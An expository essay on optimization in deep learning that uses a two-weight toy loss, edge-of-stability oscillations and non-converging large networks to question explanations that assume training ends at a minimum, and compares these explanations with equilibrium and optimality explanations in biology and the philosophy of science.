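# Non-convergence, the edge of stability and early stopping as problems for explanations by optimum

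## Loss, minima and flat directions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. Many theories of deep learning explain a trained network by assuming that training ends at a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Theorists work out what the minima, or the flatter ones, have in common and expect the network to share it. But real training runs often end elsewhere. Some oscillate and never settle, some keep drifting among weights that fit the data equally well, and engineers stop many runs while the loss is still falling. How much the theories explain in these cases depends on some geometry, most of which can be shown with a loss that has only two weights.

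### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and tracks OpenAI's progress by perplexity, the exponential of this loss. Networks that output a quantity instead of probabilities often use the squared loss, the square of the difference between output and target.

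The word "loss" covers two averages. The training loss is the average over the N examples in the training set:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for all the weights, f(xᵢ; w) for the network's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ for the target, and ℓ for the penalty on one example. The expected loss is the average penalty over the whole data distribution μ. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, writes it as E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼μ[ℓ(f(x; w), y)]. Nobody can compute it for text or photographs, so people estimate it on data held out from training. OpenAI, for example, published the losses of 13 base models on one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These losses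 measure how well each model predicts unseen code. They don't establish whether any of the 13 runs ended at a minimum of its training loss, which is usually the loss theorists mean when they speak of a minimum.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, write the update as

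wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

where η is the step size, also known as the learning rate.

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the entire training set at each step, which is slow with millions of examples. In practice, people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient over a new, small random sample, called a mini-batch, at each step. Most optimizers now in use build on SGD. A mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it by a random amount at any single step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that almost nobody trains neural networks with the full-batch method, although it is the conceptual basis of SGD. Full-batch gradient descent appeals to theorists because it has no randomness, so sampling noise cannot cause any odd behavior they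 see in it.

### Minima and curvature

A stationary point is a setting w* at which the gradient is zero:

∇L(w*) = 0

If full-batch gradient descent lands exactly on a stationary point, it stays there because the gradient is zero. A minimum is a stationary point w* where L(w* + δ) ≥ L(w*) for every sufficiently small change δ. It is a global minimum if no parameter setting has a lower loss.

Telling a minimum from other stationary points takes second derivatives. The Hessian H is the table of all of them, with one row and one column for each weight and the entry ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ in row i and column j. For a step of length t from a stationary point, in a direction v of length one, the loss is approximately

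L(w* + tv) ≈ L(w*) + ½t² vᵀHv

The number vᵀHv is the curvature in the direction v. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular to one another, and the curvature along each equals its eigenvalue. The loss rises on both sides along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and falls on both sides along one with a negative eigenvalue, so a point with a negative eigenvalue cannot be a minimum. An eigenvalue of zero does not by itself determine whether the loss rises, falls or stays flat, because the quadratic term is zero and any change depends on higher-order terms.

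Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the most curved direction:

S(w) = λ₁(H(w))

Other authors have used "sharpness" for other quantities, often suggesting that low sharpness goes with good performance on new data. Cohen, Kaur and their co-authors use it only for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and claim no such connection. Sharpness also affects optimization, since gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable along directions whose curvature exceeds 2/η. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues by multiplying it with selected vectors, without ever writing out the full matrix.

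### A loss with two weights

The smallest network with two layers has one input x, a first weight a, a second weight b, and the output b·a·x. If the training set is a single example, input 1 with target 1, then half the squared loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the same loss with vectors in place of the two numbers. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) studies the wider class of losses that depend on two weights only through their product.

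The gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)). If training starts at (2, 1) with step size 0.1, the product is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). The first step therefore leads to (1.9, 0.8), where the loss is about 0.135, and the second to about (1.86, 0.70), where it is about 0.046. Further steps bring the weights to about (1.81, 0.55), whose product is 1. A run from (1, 2) ends at the mirror image, (0.55, 1.81). Both endpoints have zero loss, and the runs reach different ones only because they start from different weights.

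The gradient is zero at a = b = 0 and wherever ab = 1. At the origin the loss is ½ and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point, and moving from it to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss. Every point on the curve ab = 1 has zero loss and is therefore a global minimum, since a squared loss cannot be negative.

The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1, which equals 1 on the curve ab = 1. On this curve the eigenvalues have sum a² + b² and product a²b² − 1 = 0, so they are 0 and a² + b². Wang and her co-authors prove the same for the vector version, with squared lengths in place of a² and b².

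| Minimum (a, b) | Output for input x | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 0 and 2 | 0.005 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 0 and 4.25 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 0 and 100.01 | 0.5 |

All three networks return every input unchanged, yet the last is fifty times as sharp as the first. Sharpness is therefore a property of the weights, and it can differ between networks that compute the same function. Gan notes that such a curve includes arbitrarily sharp minima. To address this difficulty, *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on a space in which all the rescaled copies of a network count as one point, so moving along the curve no longer changes the flatness.

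The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 points along the curve. At (1, 1), this is the direction in which a grows and b shrinks by the same amount. A step to (1.1, 0.9) gives a product of 0.99 and a loss of 0.00005, while an equally long step to (1.1, 1.1) gives a loss of 0.022, over 400 times as much. If b shrinks to 1/1.1 instead of 0.9, the loss stays at exactly zero. A direction along which the loss changes little or not at all is a flat direction. A minimum with flat directions is degenerate, meaning that its Hessian does not have full rank. Here, one of the two eigenvalues is zero. By contrast, the loss ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)² has a single minimum at (1, 1), where both eigenvalues are 1, and any movement away from it raises the loss. The number of zero eigenvalues is a coarse measure of degeneracy. The local learning coefficient is a finer one, an exponent for how fast the volume of nearby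 low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed excess loss shrinks.

In the literature, a "flat minimum" is usually a minimum of low sharpness, whereas a flat direction corresponds to a single eigenvalue near zero. The minimum at (10, 0.1) is very sharp but still has a flat direction.

### Why large networks have many equally good minima

A network reaches zero squared loss when it hits its target on each of d training examples, which gives d equations in n unknown weights. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so if n is larger than d, the solutions should form a surface of n − d dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves this for networks with smooth activation functions, allowing for an arbitrarily small adjustment of the data. She also shows that, for a class of smoothed activation functions, solutions exist when the last hidden layer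 of a feedforward network has at least d neurons. At a minimum on the surface, the Hessian generically has d positive eigenvalues, n − d zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. The two-weight loss is an example, with n = 2, d = 1 and a curve of minima. When the network has several outputs, each example supplies one equation per output, so a network with a million weights that fits 50,000 images with ten outputs each would have a 500,000-dimensional surface of minima.

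The counting argument guarantees only that networks on such a surface agree on the training examples, so they may differ on other inputs. For example, a network with two inputs and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the input (1, 1) with target 1, is at a minimum whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy this, but on the new input (1, 0) the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

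Other flat directions leave the output unchanged on every input, as the curve ab = 1 does. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) collect the known ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights that enter a ReLU neuron by a positive number c, and dividing all the weights that leave it by c, leaves the output unchanged. Transformers, the architecture of most language models, allow a larger family of such changes. An attention head compares positions in the text through the product of two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. If an invertible matrix is applied to one, a compensating matrix applied to the other keeps the product the same. With 64-dimensional keys, this normally gives 64² = 4,096 flat directions in a single head.

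These symmetries are continuous, so they stretch one minimum into a connected set, while discrete symmetries produce separate copies of it. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, gives the same function at a different point in weight space, and ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Flipping both signs is a discrete symmetry of the two-weight loss, and it takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Any path between these two minima must cross a point where ab = 0 and the loss is ½.

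Adding a second neuron removes the barrier. With weights a₁, b₁ for the first neuron and a₂, b₂ for the second, the loss becomes ½(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². Set a₁ = b₁ = cos θ and a₂ = b₂ = sin θ. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the loss is zero for every θ. As θ goes from 0 to π, the first neuron's weights move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second's move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and back. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar general result for reordered neurons. If a network has just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and its solution is unique apart from reordering, then adding one neuron per layer joins all the reordered copies of that solution into a single connected set.

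All of this applies to the loss alone, but many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights that varies along the valley. Adding 0.005(a² + b²) to the two-weight loss leaves only two minima, at about (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995).

The counting argument needs more weights than training examples. Large language models often don't meet this condition, because their training text has more tokens than they have weights, but flatness seems to persist without it. Arjevani reviews measurements of trained networks in which most Hessian eigenvalues lie close to zero and a few lie far from it, with the number of these outliers growing with the number of classes in the task. The pattern also holds when examples far outnumber weights, and for the expected loss, to which the counting argument doesn't apply. Arjevani traces it to a nearby, more symmetric configuration,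 at which symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero. For one family of minima in a task with k classes, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero, or 29 for 15 classes. Some of the small eigenvalues in these networks are positive, however, so moving along the corresponding directions raises the loss slightly.

Every statement so far about valleys and zero eigenvalues describes weights at a minimum, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but a trained network may not be at one. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, and some are extremely large and negative, a sign that steep descent was still available. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not know the model's training data and used a small public dataset in sequences of 64 tokens. They call their plot only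 indicative. The observations on small networks are firmer because the researchers control the whole run. In a full-batch run that Cohen, Damian and colleagues present as typical, the sharpness climbs to the instability threshold and the weights begin to oscillate, while the loss jumps up and down but decreases over time.

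## What an explanation by optimum takes for granted

A network whose weights oscillate while its loss falls in jumps still has properties that people want to explain. Many explanations treat it as though it had settled at an optimum, and they have a common form:

1. Training brings the network to an optimum of some quantity.
2. Every such optimum has property P.
3. So the trained network has property P.

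Theorists can often prove step 2 by mathematics alone. Step 1 concerns what a particular training run did, so no proof about the optimum can establish it. How much step 1 requires of the run depends on which quantity the theorist means.

### Four kinds of optimum

Some explanations assume the lowest possible loss. A standard example concerns the probabilities that a language model puts out. Suppose that only two tokens can follow a context, that the first of them follows it with frequency q, and that the model gives this token probability p. The expected loss in that context is

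−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. A model with the lowest possible expected loss is therefore calibrated: of all the tokens to which it gives a 30% chance, 30% actually come next. The argument doesn't carry over to the training loss. If a context occurs only once in the training text, the lowest training loss requires a probability of 1 for the token that followed it, whatever the true frequency.

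Other explanations need only a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby weights but not necessarily lower than at distant ones. For example, a photograph classifier may have one adjustable number for each class, called a bias, which it adds to that class's score. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to the cat bias is the average probability that the network gives to "cat" minus the share of cats in the training set. This slope is zero at any minimum, so the average probability equals the share of cats, however high the loss is.

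When the minima form a valley, theorists often single out its flattest or most degenerate point. For example, a well-known explanation of why networks do well on new data is that the noise in SGD pushes the weights towards minima of low sharpness, and that networks at such minima cope better with unfamiliar inputs. On the curve ab = 1, the flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a preference for flat minima would make the two weights equal.

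The quantity can also be the loss plus a penalty. With the weight decay term 0.005(a² + b²), a stationary point of the two-weight loss must satisfy

b(ab − 1) + 0.01a = 0 and a(ab − 1) + 0.01b = 0

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, leaves a² = b². The same reasoning shows that, for a ReLU neuron in a larger network, the vector of incoming weights and the vector of outgoing weights have the same length at an optimum of the loss plus weight decay.

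These versions can conflict on a single run. Gradient descent from (2, 1), with no penalty, ended near (1.81, 0.55), where the loss is zero but the two weights are far from equal. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at the flattest minimum, (1, 1), but only because weights that start equal receive equal gradients and stay equal. Someone who had seen only this second run might wrongly attribute its result to a tendency of gradient descent to find flat minima.

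### Equilibrium explanations in biology

Biologists have long used the same form of explanation, with natural selection in place of training. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher asked why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons then get more grandchildren, so the tendency spreads and males become less scarce. The advantage fades as the numbers even out, and the same reasoning applies when females are scarce, so equal numbers are the only stable state.

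Fisher's argument leaves out which generations had too many sons, because the numbers would have evened out in any case. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, treated this as a different kind of explanation from one that describes how an event actually came about. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, describes Sober's further distinction between a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from any starting point, and a local one, which it reaches only from some. In Sober's example, a population has two traits, and each does better when it is the rarer one. Selection leads to the same mixture from every starting point unless one trait is missing.

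The two-weight loss is similar. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the curve ab = 1 from every starting point except those on the line b = −a, which lead to the saddle point at the origin. A trained network that returns its input is therefore close to a global equilibrium, but the weights' final position on the curve is not, because it depends on where they started.

Rice's *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013) builds a general account on such cases. An optimality model specifies the available strategies and a quantity to maximize or minimize, then determines which strategy does best given the constraints. Rice's example is Geoffrey Parker's model of mating in dung flies. Longer mating fertilizes more eggs, with diminishing returns, but takes time the male could spend on other females. Given an average of 156 minutes for searching and guarding, the optimal mating time in the model is 41 minutes,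 while Parker observed 36.

Rice argues that such a model can explain without describing the causes in any actual population, and that leaving them out can be a strength, because one explanation then covers populations with very different histories. But he thinks the modeler must show that a strategy is the best available and also give a reason to expect the population to reach it and perhaps stay there. Parker's model does this by assuming that the population is infinite, so that chance plays no part, and that offspring inherit their parents' behavior perfectly.

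Other philosophers reply that these explanations are causal. Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, gives the example of a cup of coffee that has stood for hours in an office at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and is now at 70 degrees. Changing the temperature of the room would change the coffee's final temperature, so the explanation includes something the result depends on. Pendergraft also defends a causal reading. This dispute matters little for neural networks, since on either view the system must have reached its equilibrium.

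Rice (2012) objects in *Optimality Explanations* that a model can give the right number while misdescribing why the population has the trait. The same can happen in training. The run from (0.5, 0.5) reaches the flattest minimum, as predicted, but not because of a preference for flatness.

In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik (2008) argues that how closely a population must match the optimum for a model to succeed depends on how biologists use the model. In what she calls the strong use, they claim that selection is the only important influence on a trait and has had enough time to bring the trait to the optimum, so even a small mismatch counts against them. In the weak use, they claim only that the model correctly describes what selection contributes, and they allow that chance, genetics or lack of time may keep the trait away from the optimum.

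Her example is a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*. When a female lays eggs in a host that already holds another female's brood, the optimality model predicts that she produces a higher proportion of sons when the first brood is larger. The biologist Steven Orzack found that the observed proportions fit the prediction badly and varied a great deal. He suspected that the second female detects a chemical left by the first and adjusts her own brood imprecisely. He still valued the model for what it showed about the selection pressures.

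Claims about neural networks divide in the same way. A weak claim about calibration is that when a model's probability for a token is too low, more training on representative text tends to raise it. This can be true even if training stops far from any minimum, but it doesn't show how accurate the probabilities have become. A theorist needs the strong use to conclude that the trained network is calibrated.

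### The four assumptions

The strong use rests on four assumptions about the run. One of them, arrival, is that training reaches the optimum. Evidence against it includes a loss that is still falling when the run stops, a gradient well above zero over the full training set, and a strongly negative eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, lists lack of time, chance and genetics among the things that can keep a population from its optimum. A loss curve that looks level is weak evidence of arrival. If the two-weight network starts at (0.001, 0.001) with step size 0.1, its loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in the first 48 steps, then almost to zero over the next 50 or so.

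An optimizer that reaches the neighborhood of a minimum may still be unable to stay there. With step size 0.1, the stability limit 2/η is 20, far below the sharpness of the minimum at (10, 0.1), so a tiny displacement in the steep direction there grows about ninefold with each step. If the weights keep moving after the average loss has leveled off, whether they oscillate or drift along the valley, that is evidence that the optimizer has not stayed at a minimum. This weakens the explanation only if P changes as the weights move.

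Route-independence means that other routes would also have led to an optimum with P, though not necessarily to the same weights. It fails if a different random start, training data order or step size gives a network without P. Potochnik illustrates a version of this problem in biology with kangaroos. Even if running on two legs were better for them than hopping, the first changes in that direction would be harmful, so selection starting from a hopping animal wouldn't get there. Similarly, a run from (−1, −2) with small steps ends on the negative branch of ab = 1 and never crosses to the positive one.

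The remaining assumption, nearness, is that networks close to the optimum share its properties. Norton (2012) points out in *Approximation and Idealization* that a system obtained by taking a limit can have unexpected properties, so the limit may misdescribe even the systems that approach it. Small networks can show this too. At (1, 1) the Hessian of the two-weight loss has eigenvalues 2 and 0. If both weights rise by half a percent, the product becomes about 1.01 and the loss about 0.00005. The network's output barely changes, but the eigenvalues become about 2.03 and −0.01, and the Hessian cannot have a negative eigenvalue at a minimum.

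Networks with almost the same loss can also behave very differently. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and that a network with the skill gives the right token a probability of nearly one, while a network without it gives one in a hundred. Their average losses then differ by only about 0.0005. A pair of networks with almost the same loss, only one of which has P, counts against explaining P by nearness to the optimum.

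### Explanation by history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers should look at those changes and not reason only from the finished network. She calls the habit of looking only at the finished network "interpretability creationism", which is also the title of her 2023 essay in The Gradient about interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks. She compares the structures researchers find there to the traits of animals. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, some may be side effects of training, and others may have mattered only because something was later built on them.

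If she is right, a structure's presence does not show that it helps to keep the loss low. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like something the network needs.

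The 2023 essay also describes a case from its writer's own work. She and her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly, training an existing model further on a narrower task with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) each time. The resulting networks fell into clusters that generalized differently. The runs seemed to have become trapped in different basins of the loss, but one cluster might also have been an earlier stage of the other, with some runs simply slower. Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, showed both. Networks near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

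In her later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra asks what kinds of evidence would settle such questions. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry patterns unique to each mother. The patterns help the mother tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Part of the evidence for this is historical. When bird species that suffer from such parasites settle on islands without them, their eggs gradually lose the elaborate markings. European scientists had taken the prinia's patterns for camouflage.

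She then turns to a structure in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Across 25 finished models trained with different seeds, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant relation between the strength of this structure and either the loss or grammatical ability. But in three runs that they followed from the beginning, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, as the loss dropped steeply, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. When they suppressed the structure during training, grammatical ability stayed poor throughout, and when they promoted it, the jump came earlier. Neither intervention improved performance in the long run. The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence, because the structure could have appeared before the jump without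 causing it.

An equilibrium theorist has a good answer to much of this. When every route leads to the same end, the history adds nothing to the explanation of that end. Someone who wants to know why the coffee is at 70 degrees learns little from hearing that it arrived at 170 and how fast it cooled. Rice would add that the detailed account leaves out the important fact that the coffee would have reached the same temperature from a different start. Saphra herself accepts that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the input.

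But this answer depends on its premise, which can hold for one property of a network and fail for another. In the two-weight loss, nearly every route leads to a product of 1, so the network's output doesn't depend on the history. Explaining the sizes of the two weights does require the history. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference a² − b² never changes. Even with step size 0.1, it only falls from 3 to about 2.96 in the run from (2, 1), so the first weight ends up larger because it started larger.

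### A minimum as a frictionless plane

A theorist can best defend explanations by optimum by claiming that a minimum is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes a problem tractable. Real runs don't sit at minima, but real planes aren't frictionless, and physicists still get useful answers about real slopes by ignoring friction, because the simplified case shows what gravity does.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't excuse every use of a minimum. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.9 meters per second squared. If the friction coefficient is 0.05, the block accelerates about 9% more slowly, so ignoring friction does little harm. If the coefficient is 0.6, a block at rest doesn't move at all. Sober makes a similar point about natural selection by comparing a falling bowling ball with a falling feather. Gravity acts on both, but we have to measure how far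 it dominates each fall.

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, quotes Mehmet Elgin and Sober's criterion that an idealization is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Correcting it needn't require a complete theory. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that scientists can justify a model by comparing it with a somewhat more realistic one. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later included it, and his model agrees with Bohr's when the electron moves slowly compared with light. The comparison shows where Bohr's simplification was safe, even though both models treated the proton as having no parts.

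Rice objects that some idealizations can't be corrected one at a time. Physicists who explain why a liquid boils often assume infinitely many particles, because in their mathematics a sharp transition doesn't occur with finitely many. He thinks such models can still explain, because very different physical systems show the same large-scale behavior, which physicists call universality. A theorist of neural networks could make the same argument about minima, but they would have to show, by measuring real training runs, that networks trained in different ways share the property being explained.

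For explanations by optimum, the criterion comes to this. Let w be the weights with which a run actually ends and w* the optimum that the explanation invokes. The idealization is harmless for property P only if P changes little between w* and w, and "little" means little compared with the effect that the theorist wants to explain. For a property that varies smoothly, over short distances,

P(w) − P(w*) ≈ ∇P(w*) · (w − w*)

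so the change depends both on how far the run is from the optimum and on how sensitive P is in that direction. Excess loss is a poor substitute for this distance, since along a flat direction the weights can move a long way at no cost.

The explanation of the image classifier's average predictions doesn't require training to reach the minimum. If the slope of the loss with respect to the cat bias is 0.002 when training stops, the average probability of "cat" differs from the share of cats by exactly 0.002. The claim that weight decay makes a² equal to b² depends more on reaching the minimum. The penalty changes very slowly along the valley, so a run can have a tiny loss long before its weights are balanced.

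For most properties, researchers can't reach the optimum and have to estimate the change indirectly. They can test route-independence by rerunning training with other seeds. If P varies from seed to seed, an explanation that cites only the optimum leaves out whatever caused the variation. If P appears in every run, the result is less conclusive, because when all the runs stop at the same step, P may be a feature of that stage of training.

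A second check is to change the step size. A run can miss its minimum because the step size makes it oscillate, and a smaller step generally brings the weights closer to the minimum. But changing the step size from the start of training also changes the path the weights take. To separate the two effects, researchers can continue training from one saved checkpoint with several step sizes, giving the smaller ones more steps to make up for their slower progress. If P differs among the copies once their losses have leveled off, it depends on how the run moves near the minimum and not just on where the minimum is.

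They can also continue training. If P fades, the network had a transient mechanism, one that forms during training and disappears with more of it, and no optimum can explain its presence. If P persists through ten times as many steps, the case for the optimum gets stronger, but P could still change later, as the slow start from (0.001, 0.001) illustrates.

All three checks are easy for small networks and hard for large ones. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints of their models, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still. Her 2023 essay recommends models with published checkpoints, including Pythia and MultiBERTs. The 25 BERT models she compared came from MultiBERTs. With these models, anyone can test whether a property lasted from one checkpoint to the next, and MultiBERTs also allows a comparison across seeds.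 Changing the step size or training for longer still takes new computation.

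## What it means for training to converge

Training a network for longer tests an explanation only if it is clear what should stop changing. People usually call a network converged when its loss curve levels off. Four things may or may not have settled by then: the loss, the gradient, the weights, and the function that the network computes, including its answers on single inputs. An explanation by optimum needs the gradient to vanish and the weights to stay at a minimum, and a level loss curve establishes neither. Three runs on the two-weight loss, all starting at (0.5, 0.5), show how the four can come apart:

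| Step size | Weights | Loss | Length of the gradient | Output for input x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | settle at (1, 1) | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | settles at x |
| 0.1, halved after every step | settle near (0.58, 0.58) | levels off at 0.22 | levels off at 0.54 | settles at 0.33x |
| 1.1 throughout | alternate between (0.815, 0.815) and (1.116, 1.116) | alternates between 0.057 and 0.030 | stays at 0.39 | alternates between 0.66x and 1.25x |

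With a constant step size of 0.1, the weights settle at a minimum. If the step size starts at 0.1 and halves after every update, the weights also settle, but far from any minimum, because the step sizes add up to only 0.2. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) warn that a rapidly vanishing step size can force weights to stop at arbitrary points, regardless of the loss there. Many training recipes shrink the step size towards the end, so the fact that the weights have stopped moving is weak evidence that they are at a minimum.

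The run with step size 1.1 never stops moving, but its loss averaged over any two successive steps is constant at about 0.043, so a plot of that average would be a flat line.

### The two-point cycle

When a = b = x, each update replaces x with x − ηx(x² − 1). Even the flattest minimum has sharpness 2, which exceeds the stability limit 2/η = 1.82, so gradient descent cannot settle there. (Why such a step is too large is a matter for the next section.) Close to x = 1, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by about −1.2, so the weights jump to the other side and land slightly farther away. Farther out the loss no longer behaves like a parabola, and the growth stops when each step exactly undoes the one before. If x and y are the two values between which the weights then alternate, the update rule requires

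xy = 1/η and (x + y)² = 1 + 3/η

For η = 1.1 the solutions are 0.815 and 1.116. The distance between them is √(1 − 1/η), so the cycle exists only when the step size η is above 1, and its two points merge at the minimum as η falls to 1. The gradients at the two points are equal in size and opposite in direction.

The average output is (1 + 1/η)/2 times the input, or about 0.95x, although every minimum gives exactly x. Averaging the weights doesn't recover the minimum either, since the midpoint is (0.965, 0.965) and gives 0.93x. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives more generally how the center of an oscillation around a stationary point moves away from that point as the oscillation grows.

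Chen and Bruna (2022) proved in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* that gradient descent on this loss converges to the cycle for step sizes between 1 and about 1.121, apart from exceptional starting points, provided both weights stay positive. This holds even if the weights start unequal. Near the cycle with η = 1.1, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth every two steps. With very small steps, the endpoint depends on the starting point. The large-step run therefore violates the assumption of arrival but comes closer than small-step training to satisfying route-independence.

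Other losses can produce such cycles too. Chen and Bruna show that a loss f with a single weight has two-point cycles near a minimum if, at that minimum, f‴ is not zero and 3(f‴)² is greater than f″f⁗. A parabola fails this condition, and gradient descent on it diverges when the step is too large. Gan proves, under a related condition, that runs starting close enough to the minimum converge to the cycle when the step size is slightly above the threshold.

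Larger steps produce more complicated motion. Chen and Bruna studied matrix factorization, which is the two-weight problem with matrices in place of the weights. As they raised the step size, they saw cycles of two points, then cycles of four, and then roughly chaotic movement.

A minimum depends only on the loss, but a cycle also depends on the step size. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) makes the general point that changing the step size moves the two-point cycles but not the stationary points. So an explanation of the 0.95 has to include the step size, 1.1, which is not part of the loss.

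### Large networks whose loss levels off

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the loss also levels off without the gradient vanishing in networks of realistic size. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the photographs of ImageNet with the standard schedule, in which the step size starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the training data). Within each stretch of constant step size, the loss leveled off, but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same and the noise in the mini-batch gradients grew.

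To check whether the steps had been too large or the run too short, they trained for 90 epochs with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient did not approach zero in any of these runs. Because some of the loss curves were still falling, they continued the run with step size 0.01 to 300 epochs. That run made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient didn't shrink.

To test whether the effect was peculiar to ResNet-101 and ImageNet, they also trained a four-layer version of Transformer-XL, a language model, on WT103, a collection of Wikipedia text. One run used a step size that began at 0.00025 and decreased along a cosine curve, and others used constant step sizes of 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.00025. They found the same pattern, with the nonzero gradient even more prominent.

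Another possibility is that the gradient was mismeasured. A gradient computed on a sample is on average longer than the true one, because sampling noise adds length. On ImageNet, the estimated length fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with about 160,000 images, by which point it had almost stopped changing.

A nonzero gradient alone would not be very surprising, since SGD noise keeps the weights from settling even in the simplest bowl-shaped loss. In such a bowl, smaller steps bring the weights closer to the bottom, where the gradient is smaller. But Zhang and colleagues found that smaller steps led to larger gradients.

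Training loss looks steady partly because of how people plot it. The usual curve averages the mini-batch losses over each epoch, while the weights are changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss over the whole training set at the end of each epoch, the curve was much more jagged.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the gradient did go to zero. This network could fit its training set, and once a network gives the right class a probability near one on every example, each example's gradient is close to zero. On ImageNet, the gradients of different examples kept pointing in different directions. Language models resemble the ImageNet case more closely, because the same context often continues in different ways. But the language model they trained was tiny by current standards, so their measurements don't settle what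 happens in the largest models.

### A steady loss with changing answers

An average over many examples can hide large changes on a few. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the loss on every training image. Early in training, the network came to treat a blue background as evidence for the class "plane". Later, one step would raise the probability of "plane" for all images with sky, and the next would lower it again. The loss on planes in the sky and the loss on other things in the sky moved in opposite directions, and the swings grew. Such images are a small part of the data, so the swings barely affected the overall loss until they were large enough to make it spike.

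As a check, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a synthetic picture that was just a block of sky color, and its class probabilities oscillated too. They had found their groups by picking the images whose loss had changed most and sorting them by eye. The swings are real, but choosing images this way can't show what share of a network's answers are unstable.

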